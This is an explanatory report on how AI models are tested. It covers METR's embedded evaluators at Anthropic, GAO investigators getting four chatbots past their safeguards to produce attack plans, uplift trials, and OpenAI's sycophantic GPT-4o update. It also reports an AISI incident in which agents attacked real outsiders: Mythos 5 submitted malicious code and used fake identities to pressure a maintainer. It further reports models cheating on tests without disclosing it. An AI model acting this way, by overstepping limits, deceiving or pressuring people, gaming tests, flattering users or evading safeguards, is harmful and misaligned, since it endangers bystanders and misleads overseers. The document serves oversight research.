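| Who chooses the testers? | The company | The company | The government | The testers or their sponsor |
| Who pays? | The company | Often the company, though some evaluators live on donations | Taxpayers | The testers or their sponsor |
| Who grants access, and for how long? | The company, for as long as it likes | The company, which can usually end it | The company, by agreement | Nobody, but the company can suspend accounts |
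| Who sets the scope? | The company | The company, or both sides by negotiation | The government, within what the company provides | The testers |
| Who may publish? | The company | It depends on the agreement | The government | The testers |
| Who can stop a release? | The company's leaders | The company's leaders | The company's leaders, unless the government uses other powers | Nobody, because the model is already out |

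### Company teams and hired experts

A company's own testers have no formal independence, but they see the most. They can examine a model during training, read internal records and ask the engineers who built it. Their lack of independence becomes a problem when outsiders have to rely on their reports. Anthropic's reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, yet its chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged in September 2026 that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, read that line as an admission that a long report can still be incomplete.

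In AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, the AI safety researcher Heidy Khlaaf points out that independent assessment of a company's claims has always been a core requirement for military and safety-critical systems. Khlaaf was objecting to the Pentagon's plans to use the leading companies' models without enough independent testing.

Hired experts can add knowledge that a company lacks, as the chemists and lawyers who tested GPT-4 did. But the company picks them, decides which version they see and usually owns the results. Even an honest expert can miss a problem that lies outside the assignment.

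### Evaluators with a desk inside the company

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei proposed that every leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. The evaluators would verify that the company followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess whether its models and training processes were producing the behaviour it intended. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

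Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that METR had started work on these terms and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic wanted evaluators who had expertise in testing advanced models and held no equity in the company they were testing. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees moved into Anthropic's offices, with company equipment and access to internal tools. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and Accenture, a consulting firm. Judging a consulting firm's independence also requires knowing what other business it does with the company it evaluates.

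Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reported that Anthropic could not veto METR's conclusions. Anthropic could still remove information from them, and it soon did. On 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The assessment discloses at the top that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

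It is reasonable for a company to protect that, particularly one that wants the industry to slow down. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers most want to see evidence when it is ambiguous. Outsiders have little means of checking METR's judgement.

The agreement did let METR disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether METR's findings depended heavily on the redacted material. METR listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are. The Defense Science Board had wanted a similar record from Millennium Challenge.

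### Is METR too close to Anthropic?

A month before METR's staff moved in, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it was not, because METR was not really independent, had too few people, and Anthropic could take away any authority it had. On independence, Gyges could cite METR's own disclosure that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also worked from a shared research centre that hosted some of those companies' staff. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would generally have to withdraw from the audit.

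The objection about authority is hard to answer. A company that has invited evaluators in can ask them to leave, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisor, and the evaluators know this whenever they consider publishing something unwelcome. Six people also can't follow everything that happens in a company with thousands of employees, so it matters a great deal whether they or the company choose what they examine.

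The social ties are a serious problem mainly where the evidence is ambiguous, because a friendly evaluator can then choose the more favorable interpretation without being dishonest. METR described much of its redacted evidence as ambiguous. Such ties would be hard to avoid altogether, since few people know how to evaluate the most advanced models and many of them know one another.

Gyges goes too far in suggesting that the plan looks like an attempt to evade oversight. METR opened its report by announcing that Anthropic had removed most of the best evidence, which an evaluator captured by Anthropic would probably not have done. That notice is some evidence of METR's independence, but it doesn't show much about what METR would do with a finding that could delay a valuable product.

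A law requiring embedded evaluators could deal with part of the problem, because a company could no longer end the arrangement when it disliked a report. Amodei made such evaluators one of five principles for American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). The law would still have to settle who chose the evaluators, since a company that could pick from an approved list would have a reason to pick the most lenient.

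Amodei also wrote that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from liability for harm. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the passage and strongly agrees, though he finds Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate" in general. Liability also matters for independence, because companies would have more to gain from a lenient evaluator if a favourable evaluation worked as a defence in court.

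Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, said that a useful evaluation depends on the evaluators' expertise and on tests that others can repeat, as well as on access, EconoTimes reported. An evaluation that relies on confidential evidence is hard for others to repeat.

### What companies show to governments

AI companies do not pay government testers' salaries, but they generally control the testers' access to anything unreleased. When a company cooperates, that access can be very good. Between May and August 2025, OpenAI worked with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, on safeguards against biological misuse. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI said it had provided prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models without safeguards, internal policy guidance and access to the models it uses for safety monitoring.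 Anthropic said it had given British and American government researchers access to its models at different stages of development, and to the classifier that helps it block harmful requests.

Testers who have both the unprotected model and the separate safeguards can work out which safeguard failed. A member of the public who gets a refusal can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or a filter blocked the answer.

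The United States extended its own programme in May 2026. Rozen and Godoy reported in *Factbox-What we know about US stress tests of Google, xAI and Microsoft* that Google DeepMind, xAI and Microsoft had joined the programme, which lets government scientists assess the risks of unreleased models.

### The American framework of August 2026

The executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models. Stanciuc (2026) reported on 4 August in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the White House had finished the framework by its deadline. Before a model's wider release, officials would measure how well it could carry out cyberattacks.

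National security agencies first build a classified set of tests, with a classified threshold, to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". If it is, they ask the developer to give the government access for up to 30 days before giving it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure and want early access to defend themselves.

The framework covers only hacking, so a model could pass every test in it and still give good advice on making a biological weapon. Officials also told companies that they would not test open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, according to a Reuters report cited in PYMNTS's *White House Tests AI Hackers, Skips Open Models*. Testing before release would be more valuable for these models than for those that stay on a company's own computers, because an open-weight model can't be withdrawn once it is released. The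 argument for leaving them out is that anybody can test them after release.

The government has not published full details of how it will evaluate models. Some secrecy is sensible, because a company that knew the questions could train its model to do well on them, and a hacker might learn from them. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from telling a demanding test from an easy one. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported that lawmakers attacked the administration's wider AI strategy as "ad-hoc".

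In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and makes the final decision on whether a model meets it, and that no outside expert could notice if the standard were badly designed. Liu adds that the government has published no criteria for becoming a trusted partner, so no one can judge whether it chose the right companies.

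Liu would have federally funded research centres, such as MITRE's national security centre and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, do the assessments. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't need money from AI companies. The assessment would take longer, and government agencies would still make the final decision. Liu also wants the government's standards institute to publish what a trusted partner must be able to do.

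Liu's plan would be an improvement, but it would make assessors more independent of the companies than of the government. The Defense Department would designate the assessors, and the NSA is part of that department. An assessor might hesitate to criticise its main customer's test. The Navy's submarine red team had less to fear because it didn't report to the programme's management.

Governments can also dislike a finding for their own reasons. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* describes an unpublished US government report on a red-teaming exercise. One anonymous participant suspected that officials had suppressed it because of political resistance to work on diversity. Another theory was that the government's interest had shifted to weapons of mass destruction. Neither explanation involves a company, so a government tester can be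 fully independent of industry and still have a sponsor who doesn't want the findings published.

A voluntary framework gives the government no power to stop a release, though the government may have other ways to do so. Vonk (2026) mentions in *Anthropic wants to slow AI down* that the US government had Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 pulled in June 2026.

### The Government Accountability Office's covert tests

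In the airport tests of the 1990s, a red team turned up unannounced, and none of these arrangements resembles that. The nearest AI counterpart came in spring 2026, when the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested four AI products without telling their developers. In an earlier report, GAO had described red teaming at AI companies by relaying the developers' own accounts, but this time its investigators used the products themselves.

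Senator Maggie Hassan had asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO) how people could use commercial AI tools for malicious purposes. Mascaro (2026) reports in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* that the audit ran from December 2025 to October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026), the GAO consulted experts before choosing its scenarios and used figures from April 2026 to identify ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok as the four most used platforms.

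One scenario was a bombing meant to kill many people, and the other was an attack on the electrical grid meant to damage the economy. Investigators randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario and ran each test once. In the published results, they called the platforms A to D and did not reveal which platform each letter stood for.

All four platforms produced a plan that GAO considered feasible, each in less than 12 hours. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released to the public on 18 November, says the plans included specific targets and methods. In every case, the platform's safeguards refused a request, removed information or suspended an account, but the investigators got past them with techniques already in common use. GAO did not publish its prompts or the instructions it obtained.

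The investigators then checked whether the plans would work by doing their own research, watching the proposed locations and interviewing experts, including the commander of a large city's bomb squad, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). The experts said that the bombs would detonate and that the attack on the grid would have an effect. GAO judged the plans viable even though site visits revealed mistakes. One plan had roads in the wrong place, and in another case high walls would have made the targets hard to see.

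This checking is a strength of the test because a bomb squad commander can judge a bomb much better than someone scoring replies on a scale. Many AI tests stop when the model gives an answer that looks dangerous, and the attackers and reviewers in Anthropic's 2022 study often disagreed about which answers counted.

### What the companies answered

All four companies, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI (which makes Grok), told GAO that they had improved their products since the tests. Google noted that GAO had tested earlier models, and SpaceXAI said it was working to improve safety with each release. Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester could get harmful material by lying about the purpose of a request, but said it could not verify the findings. GAO had shared its findings with companies that asked for them, so it is unclear what Anthropic still needed to verify them.

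In a private discussion, one company that had reviewed more than 300 of GAO's prompts said that a third had received harmless answers, a third refusals and a third a redirection towards something safer. Kevin Walsh, who spoke for GAO about the tests, described this as "almost showing off their safeguards", according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026).

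If those thirds are roughly right, few of the answers could have been plainly harmful, yet the agency still got an attack plan. Perhaps the thirds were very approximate and a few harmful answers supplied most of the plan. Or perhaps much of the plan came from answers that seemed harmless one at a time. GAO said the information was not new and that the platforms had compiled it in hours instead of weeks or months, which fits the second explanation. Either way, the share of prompts a model refuses is a poor measure of safety against somebody who can keep asking.

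### How much can four tests prove?

Four successes in four attempts are better evidence than they may sound. Suppose that testers of this kind would succeed only half the time, and that the platforms were equally hard to beat. The chance of four successes would be

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 6%.

A skilled and persistent tester could probably get a plan out of these products more often than not in spring 2026. The tests can't rank the companies, because one run per platform is far too few and the two scenarios may not have been equally difficult. Anthropic objected to the comparison between models, and on this point it was right. GAO withheld the names, which at least discouraged readers from ranking the companies themselves.

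The agency also acknowledged that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience. Its investigators may have been better at this than most would-be attackers. None of the four tests measured how far the same investigators would have got in 12 hours with a search engine and no AI model. The estimate of weeks or months may be right, but an uplift trial would test it better.

The investigators also never tried to carry out the plans, so the tests provide little evidence about whether the police or the companies would have caught a real attacker in time. An account suspension may only inconvenience a tester, but it could alert a company to someone dangerous if its staff followed up.

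Hassan was not a neutral sponsor, since she is due to take over the Senate's homeland security committee in January 2027 and has promised hearings on AI risks. Her request also asked how people could misuse AI, which made a successful attack more useful to her than a failed one. Team B's instructions also leaned towards one answer, but Team B produced opinions about Soviet intentions, while GAO had four plans that specialists could examine. Bias in a request matters less when outsiders can check the result, but only GAO's chosen experts and the companies could check these plans.

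GAO could repeat the tests on the newer models whenever it liked, which is a good way to check the companies' claims of improvement. The Federal Aviation Administration's red team reportedly could not repeat its tests whenever it wanted.

### What uninvited testers cannot see

Because the investigators were independent, they could see little of how the systems worked. They knew that each product's safeguards had failed, but not which ones or why. They could not see whether an internal monitor had flagged the conversations, or how close a human reviewer had come to noticing. OpenAI had given the British institute access to much of this information the year before. An engineer trying to fix the problem would learn more from a test with that kind of access.

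Uninvited testers can use only what the public can use, so they can't warn anyone about a model before its release or examine models that a company keeps for its own staff. In November, METR studied the effect of AI on research inside Anthropic, which no outsider could have done with public access alone.

The best choice of tester depends on the question. A company needs people with deep access to learn what a new model can do or why a filter failed, even if those people are a little too friendly to the company. Strangers whom the company did not choose or warn are better for testing whether the finished product resists a stranger's attacks. The missile defence programme varied its red teams' access for much the same reason. AI companies have less control over access, because anyone with an account can become a tester.

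### Legal protection for outside researchers

Independent testers risk having their accounts suspended, because companies' terms of use often forbid the requests they need to make and companies' systems can't easily distinguish a researcher from a criminal. Platforms suspended accounts during GAO's testing. A federal agency can tolerate that, but a graduate student might lose months of work, or avoid the subject for fear of a lawsuit.

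In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a remedy. They asked AI companies to promise not to take legal action against researchers who acted in good faith and followed the company's rules for disclosing flaws, and not to suspend their accounts for doing the research. Computer security researchers already have some protection of this kind, because in 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to bring hacking charges for good-faith security research. That policy does not stop a company from suing, and it is less clear that persuading a chatbot to give harmful advice counts as security research.

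One risk is that criminals would call themselves researchers. A company could guard against this by approving researchers in advance, but it would then be choosing its own testers again and might leave out its harshest critics. Longpre and colleagues suggested letting a third party, such as a university, vouch for researchers, or offering an independent appeal to people whose accounts a company had suspended. Either would work better for academics than for amateurs without an institution, and amateurs have found some of the best-known ways around AI safeguards.

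## Do AI tests model a real adversary?

Most AI tests don't imitate any particular attacker, even when the testers are independent. A tester may have far more patience or far less skill than a real criminal, and in that case the result doesn't show how the criminal would have done. Adversary emulation in an AI test has to start with a threat model, which describes the type of person or group that might cause harm, their skill, money, time, tools and aim, and the route they might take.

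Suppose a company worries that its chatbot will help with fraud. Its threat model might be a gang of three who already run telephone scams in English, have ordinary paid accounts, can spend $200 a month and want to start defrauding pensioners in Portuguese within a month. The company could hire three people with roughly those skills, give them the same budget and deadline, and ask Portuguese speakers to judge the scripts they produce. If it only tells testers to "get the model to help with fraud", one may take ten minutes to get a script that the gang could have copied from a website, and another may give up on a safeguard that the gang would have beaten in a week.

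### How often testers name an attacker

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reviewed six exercises, including Microsoft's on Bing Chat and OpenAI's on GPT-4, and 104 research papers. In the six exercises, broad aims such as finding "harmful" behaviour were more common than specific ones. The reviewers sorted the papers by the threat model "implied or specified in each", so they sometimes had to infer it.

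The attacker's assumed abilities also varied between papers. In some, the attacker can only type requests. In others, the attacker can corrupt the training data, or run copies of a model with and without its safety training. Typing requests requires only an account, while running the copies requires the model's files and the computers to run them, so a defence against one of these attackers may do nothing against the other.

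The term "threat model" no longer had to include an adversary. In the survey it means the risks under test, such as whether a model will give out a recipe for explosives. Feffer and colleagues did propose questions for future exercises, including whether the testers' resources realistically match the adversary's. In the exercises they reviewed, crowd workers and members of the public typically had only 30 to 50 minutes per task.

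The survey covers only what organisations had published by early 2024, and companies may have had better threat models that they kept to themselves.

### Borrowing from people who break into networks

In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue that AI red teaming should become a branch of the older practice of testing computer networks. Several of them work at the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre funded by the US Defense Department. A good network red team studies what a specific group of attackers wants, what resources it has and how it has broken in before, then tries to break in the same way. Before starting, the team and the network's owner agree on rules of engagement, which cover the scope of the test, what is off limits, the team's legal protection, and when the team may publish a flaw.

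A review of 69 papers on network red teams and 99 on AI red teams found that none of the AI papers reported planning the test with the system's owner or scanning the surrounding software for weaknesses, and none of the network papers reported attacking an AI component. Real attackers don't limit themselves to one or the other. A thief who wants the customer records behind a company's chatbot might trick the model into revealing them, or might find the database password on an unprotected server.

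The review probably makes AI testing look worse than it is, because many AI papers only present a new attack technique, and there is no client to plan with. The criticism of research on jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safety rules, is harder to answer. Researchers often report how frequently a jailbreak works without checking whether a web search would have found the same information.

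Opponents of the merger think AI differs in kind from other software, and that rules from computer security would impose the wrong structure on a field that is still changing fast. They are right about some differences. Engineers can often fix a software flaw with a small code change, but researchers have known for more than a decade that tiny alterations to a picture can fool an image classifier, and they have made little progress on preventing it. Sinha and colleagues reply that network security also has flaws nobody can fully repair, which engineers manage by adding layers of defence. This is a good answer for attacks by outsiders, but a much weaker one for harms that involve no attacker.

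### How instructions change what testers find

Even testers with no adversary in mind need instructions, and the wording affects their results. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews 228 earlier exercises and methods, 38 with human attackers and 190 automated. It lists thirteen ways the set-up and instructions varied, including length, time limits and whether the instructions gave examples, but the type of attacker to imitate is not one of them. Instructions for automated attackers usually assign a role, but it tends to be something like "expert red-teaming assistant".

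They then ran an experiment with instructions that human testers had received from five organisations: Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). A language model rewrote each set for three areas of harm (physical, psychological and loss of autonomy) at three levels of detail, which produced 45 versions. The broadest versions named only the area, while the narrowest named one specific harm, such as instructions for making a particular poison. An AI attacker wrote 100 attacks from each version and used them against five AI models, for a total of 22,500 attacks, of which 20,812 gave usable data. Another AI model judged whether each reply was harmful enough to count as a success.

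Attackers given the broadest instructions succeeded 18.3% of the time, compared with 16.1% for intermediate instructions and 17.3% for the narrowest. Naming a specific psychological harm raised the success rate, while naming a specific physical harm lowered it, probably because models refuse requests about well-known dangers most reliably. Attackers whose instructions included examples succeeded 21.7% of the time, compared with 14.4% for the others. Those whose instructions included a definition of harm succeeded less often than those without one, at 15.1% compared with 18.7%.

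The figures for examples and definitions are the least reliable, since they come from comparing only five original sets of instructions, which also differed in other ways. The advantage of broad wording is small and could be misleading, because the scoring counted a mildly harmful success the same as a severe one. All the attackers were AI models, and people might respond differently to the same instructions.

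The area of harm mattered more. Switching from one area to another changed the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, compared with 1.31 for switching target models. So when a company reports few harmful replies, readers need to know which harms it told testers to look for almost as much as which model they tested.

### Three kinds of AI test

People often call all of the following "red teaming" or "safety testing", but a developer learns something different from each.

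| Test | What happens | What a developer learns | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting for any bad output | Testers try to get a harmful reply by whatever means they can | That a particular failure is possible | Who would use the reply, and whether it would help them |
| Capability test | The model works through a set of problems | How well the model does on those problems | Any human user |
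| Uplift trial | People attempt a task with or without the model | How much the model helps people like these | Attackers with other skills or more time |

Anthropic's crowd workers in 2022 were prompting for any bad output. So were the Government Accountability Office's investigators, who had no comparison group.

The Virology Capabilities Test measures how well a model answers questions about practical problems in virology. According to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a leading model did better on it than 94% of expert virologists. But a beginner might not know what to ask the model, or might ruin the experiment through poor lab technique even with perfect advice.

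Capability scores can also be wrong because the model cheats, for example by exploiting a flaw in the task instead of solving it. Every model AISI had tested for cheating tried to cheat, and the models did not reliably disclose it when asked.

### How an uplift trial works

In an uplift trial, researchers choose the kind of person they are worried about and a harmless task that requires similar skills to the dangerous one. They recruit people of that kind and randomly divide them into two groups, one that can use AI models and the internet and one that can use only the internet. Judges who don't know which group a participant is in decide who has succeeded. The uplift is the difference between the groups' success rates.

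*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a real laboratory. The trial tested whether AI would help a beginner who had no expert to ask. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their tasks were proxies for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how, and blocked e-mail and messaging to prevent outside help. The 77 people in the AI group could use the leading models of the time with the safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet.

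Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Nine successes are too few to determine whether AI raised or lowered the success rate. The result is compatible with AI cutting the rate to about a quarter of the internet group's or raising it to about 2.6 times as high.

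The researchers also tracked partial progress through 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group completed each step in 21 cases. In the AI group, 69% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. A modest benefit still seems more likely than none.

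The groups with and without AI both named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect on tasks that people could do at a computer. They studied 10 people without a scientific background, who alternated between working with and without AI, and 47 people with technical training, who each worked either with AI or without it. Across eight sets of biology problems, people with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets with expert scores, the beginners with AI beat the experts working without it.

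The two results are compatible. Many of Zhang and colleagues' questions were multiple choice, and a person could do well on those by copying the model's answer. The models working alone often did better than the people using them. In the laboratory, participants also had to find the right materials, keep cells alive and notice when something had gone wrong. Zhang and colleagues' study is therefore better evidence of what the models knew in 2025, and the laboratory study is better evidence of what a beginner could do with that knowledge.

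The missile defence programme used young engineers, and Livermore used young physicists, to test whether newcomers could do the job at all, so one success was informative even without a control group. An uplift trial measures what AI adds, so researchers need to know how many people would have succeeded without it.

As in those programmes, failure is hard to interpret. The biology trial modelled a beginner's skills, tools and lack of help quite well, but it lasted only eight weeks, and student participants may give up sooner than someone who badly wants the result. By the time Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, AI companies had released stronger models. A company that waited for a trial like this before every release could release very few models, so in practice it has to rely on older trials and faster tests.

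### Harms with no enemy and attackers that never tire

Some of the harm AI does involves no adversary. A chatbot may encourage a lonely person's delusions, or a hiring tool may rank equally good applicants differently because of their names. A company needs to study ordinary users to find out how often such harm happens, and a red team imitating a criminal won't help much.

Automated attacks cause a different difficulty. A human intruder gets a few attempts at a naval base, but a program can send thousands of requests to a model. Suppose each attempt has a 0.1% chance of getting past the safeguards and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is

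1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%.

With 5,000 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is over 99%. This assumes the attempts are independent. In practice, variations on a bad idea tend to fail together, but an attacker who learns from each refusal can do better than the calculation suggests. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique for producing jailbreaks that work on many different requests, even against the best-defended systems. A threat model for AI should therefore include how many attempts the attacker can make before the company notices and closes the account.

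### When the system under test attacks someone

In military red teaming, the target may fight back but does not normally attack bystanders. AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, can attack them. In July 2026 AISI was testing how well seven models could break into simulated computer networks and find a protected piece of data. It ran the test 122 times, according to its *Incident Report*. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and the models' hacking safeguards off, to learn the most a capable attacker could do with the models.

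In 10 of the 122 runs, the agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations outside the test. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two of these, in one run. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took the other 17, in nine of its 43 runs, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real harm.

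The behaviour began on 25 July. AISI's security staff noticed it on 28 July, when data began leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and they shut everything down within about an hour. Nobody had told the agents to stay away from outsiders, because AISI had not thought it necessary. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the rules, but agents sometimes misbehaved even when the instructions were correct.

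The Navy's Red Cell went too far at Seal Beach when nobody restrained it, and AISI also had no controller watching its agents as they worked. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American (*AI agents went rogue again*), "You just don't test without monitoring." Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo Research, called the experiment good science and reasonable practice, but agreed that AISI should have had purpose-built monitoring from the start. Both are right, because AISI had good reasons to give the agents realistic conditions, and those conditions made supervision more necessary. AISI has since stopped leaving internet access open by default.

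### Did the model think it was all a simulation?

During the attack, Mythos 5 described its targets as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. If it really believed they were fictional, the incident would be mainly a failure of test design. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, October 2026) reports AISI's attempt to find out whether it did.

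The researchers took a summary of the agent's work from just before it submitted the malicious code, and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person who wasn't part of the test. They then let the model continue with simulated tools, so nothing could reach the internet. Separately, they asked the model about the maintainer.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But even with all 16, it still went ahead with the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked anyway in 3 of 25 runs. The belief that the maintainer was fictional therefore can't fully explain the attacks. The researchers think Mythos 5 was engaging in a form of "motivated reasoning", accepting poor arguments that let it finish its task. For example,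 it took a file of instructions for AI coding tools as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such files.

AISI designed the test, so it had some reason to blame the model. But it had publicly disclosed its own mistakes in August. Anthropic, which had the opposite incentive, also found similar bias in Mythos 5's reasoning when it investigated a separate incident. METR is also reviewing the AISI case.

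Järviniemi and colleagues then tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios like the original. The table gives the share of runs in which a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the share in which it wrote in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated, which they were.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Stated that its tool results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|
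| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Under 10% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |

A model that notices a test can bias the result in either direction. If it concludes that nothing around it is real, it may attack more freely than it would in ordinary use, as a player in a war game may take risks with imaginary ships. This makes GPT-6 Astra's 32% hard to interpret. If the model instead suspects that someone is checking its conduct, it may behave better than usual. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in 2% of runs, and Anthropic's newer models did so much more often. The newer models almost never attacked, but the researchers can't tell how much of the improvement came from better behaviour and how much from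 recognising the test. The Federal Aviation Administration created the same doubt about its airport tests by warning airports in advance.

One remedy is a more realistic test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, April 2026) described a set-up that none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from real use. Keeping tests this realistic will be difficult, because each of OpenAI's last three models in the table was more likely than the one before to conclude that its surroundings were simulated.

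Testers also shouldn't excuse bad behaviour just because the model thought its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which testers told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access. A configuration error had left it online, and it gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misbehaviour as important evidence even when a model says its surroundings are simulated.

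### The case for probing without an enemy in mind

The best argument against requiring a threat model for every test is that people can only write one for a danger they have already imagined. Nobody at AISI expected an agent to invent people and use them to put pressure on a stranger. In all six exercises in the 2024 survey, red teaming found harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. A threat model can also be wrong, and testers who stick to it may then repeat the error of mirror-imaging by defending against the attacks they would have made themselves.

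After broad probing, a company has many failures and no way to rank them. A threat model is more useful at that point because the company can ask who would exploit each failure, how much it would help them, and whether they could do the same thing without AI. If a failure involves no attacker, the company can ask what triggers the behaviour and how far it goes. AISI did this after its July accident, when it built the 100 scenarios and divided the attack into five stages, from looking into an outsider to sending malicious code. By late September it had reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out such attacks in simulation more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

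## What happens when AI testers bring bad news?

The public was already using GPT-6 Astra by the time AISI reported its results for the model. A finding protects people only if someone with authority acts on it, and that person often has a product to sell. In Millennium Challenge, the sponsor restricted the test, overruled results and ignored complaints. AI companies have done versions of all three since 2025, but they have also withheld models and stopped training after bad news.

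### The update that flattered its users

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after finishing the rollout, and on 2 May published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which explained what had gone wrong.

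The update had mostly done well in automated tests before release. OpenAI had also run an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions, and the few users who tried the update seemed to like it. But some of the in-house experts who talk with each new model before launch said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI considered holding the update back because of their doubts, then launched it because users had responded well. It later called the decision "the wrong call". Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and user trials over the experts.

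The users' approval was weak evidence because it came partly from the model's sycophancy. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. Flattery may then look like an improvement in a trial that measures whether users like a model. None of the release tests specifically tracked sycophancy, so the experts were the most likely to catch it.

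In OpenAI's defence, the experts hadn't identified the problem, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. A company that held back every update that felt slightly off would release very little.

OpenAI's earlier conduct is harder to excuse. Its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but the company had not made this work part of its release process. It did test for hallucination (making things up) and deception, but mostly to track its overall progress, so a bad score did not directly block a launch. The airport red team of the 1990s had a similar problem, since it kept reporting findings but few decisions depended on them.

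After withdrawing the update, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the user trial looked good and the only evidence of a problem was testers' judgement.

### Less time to test

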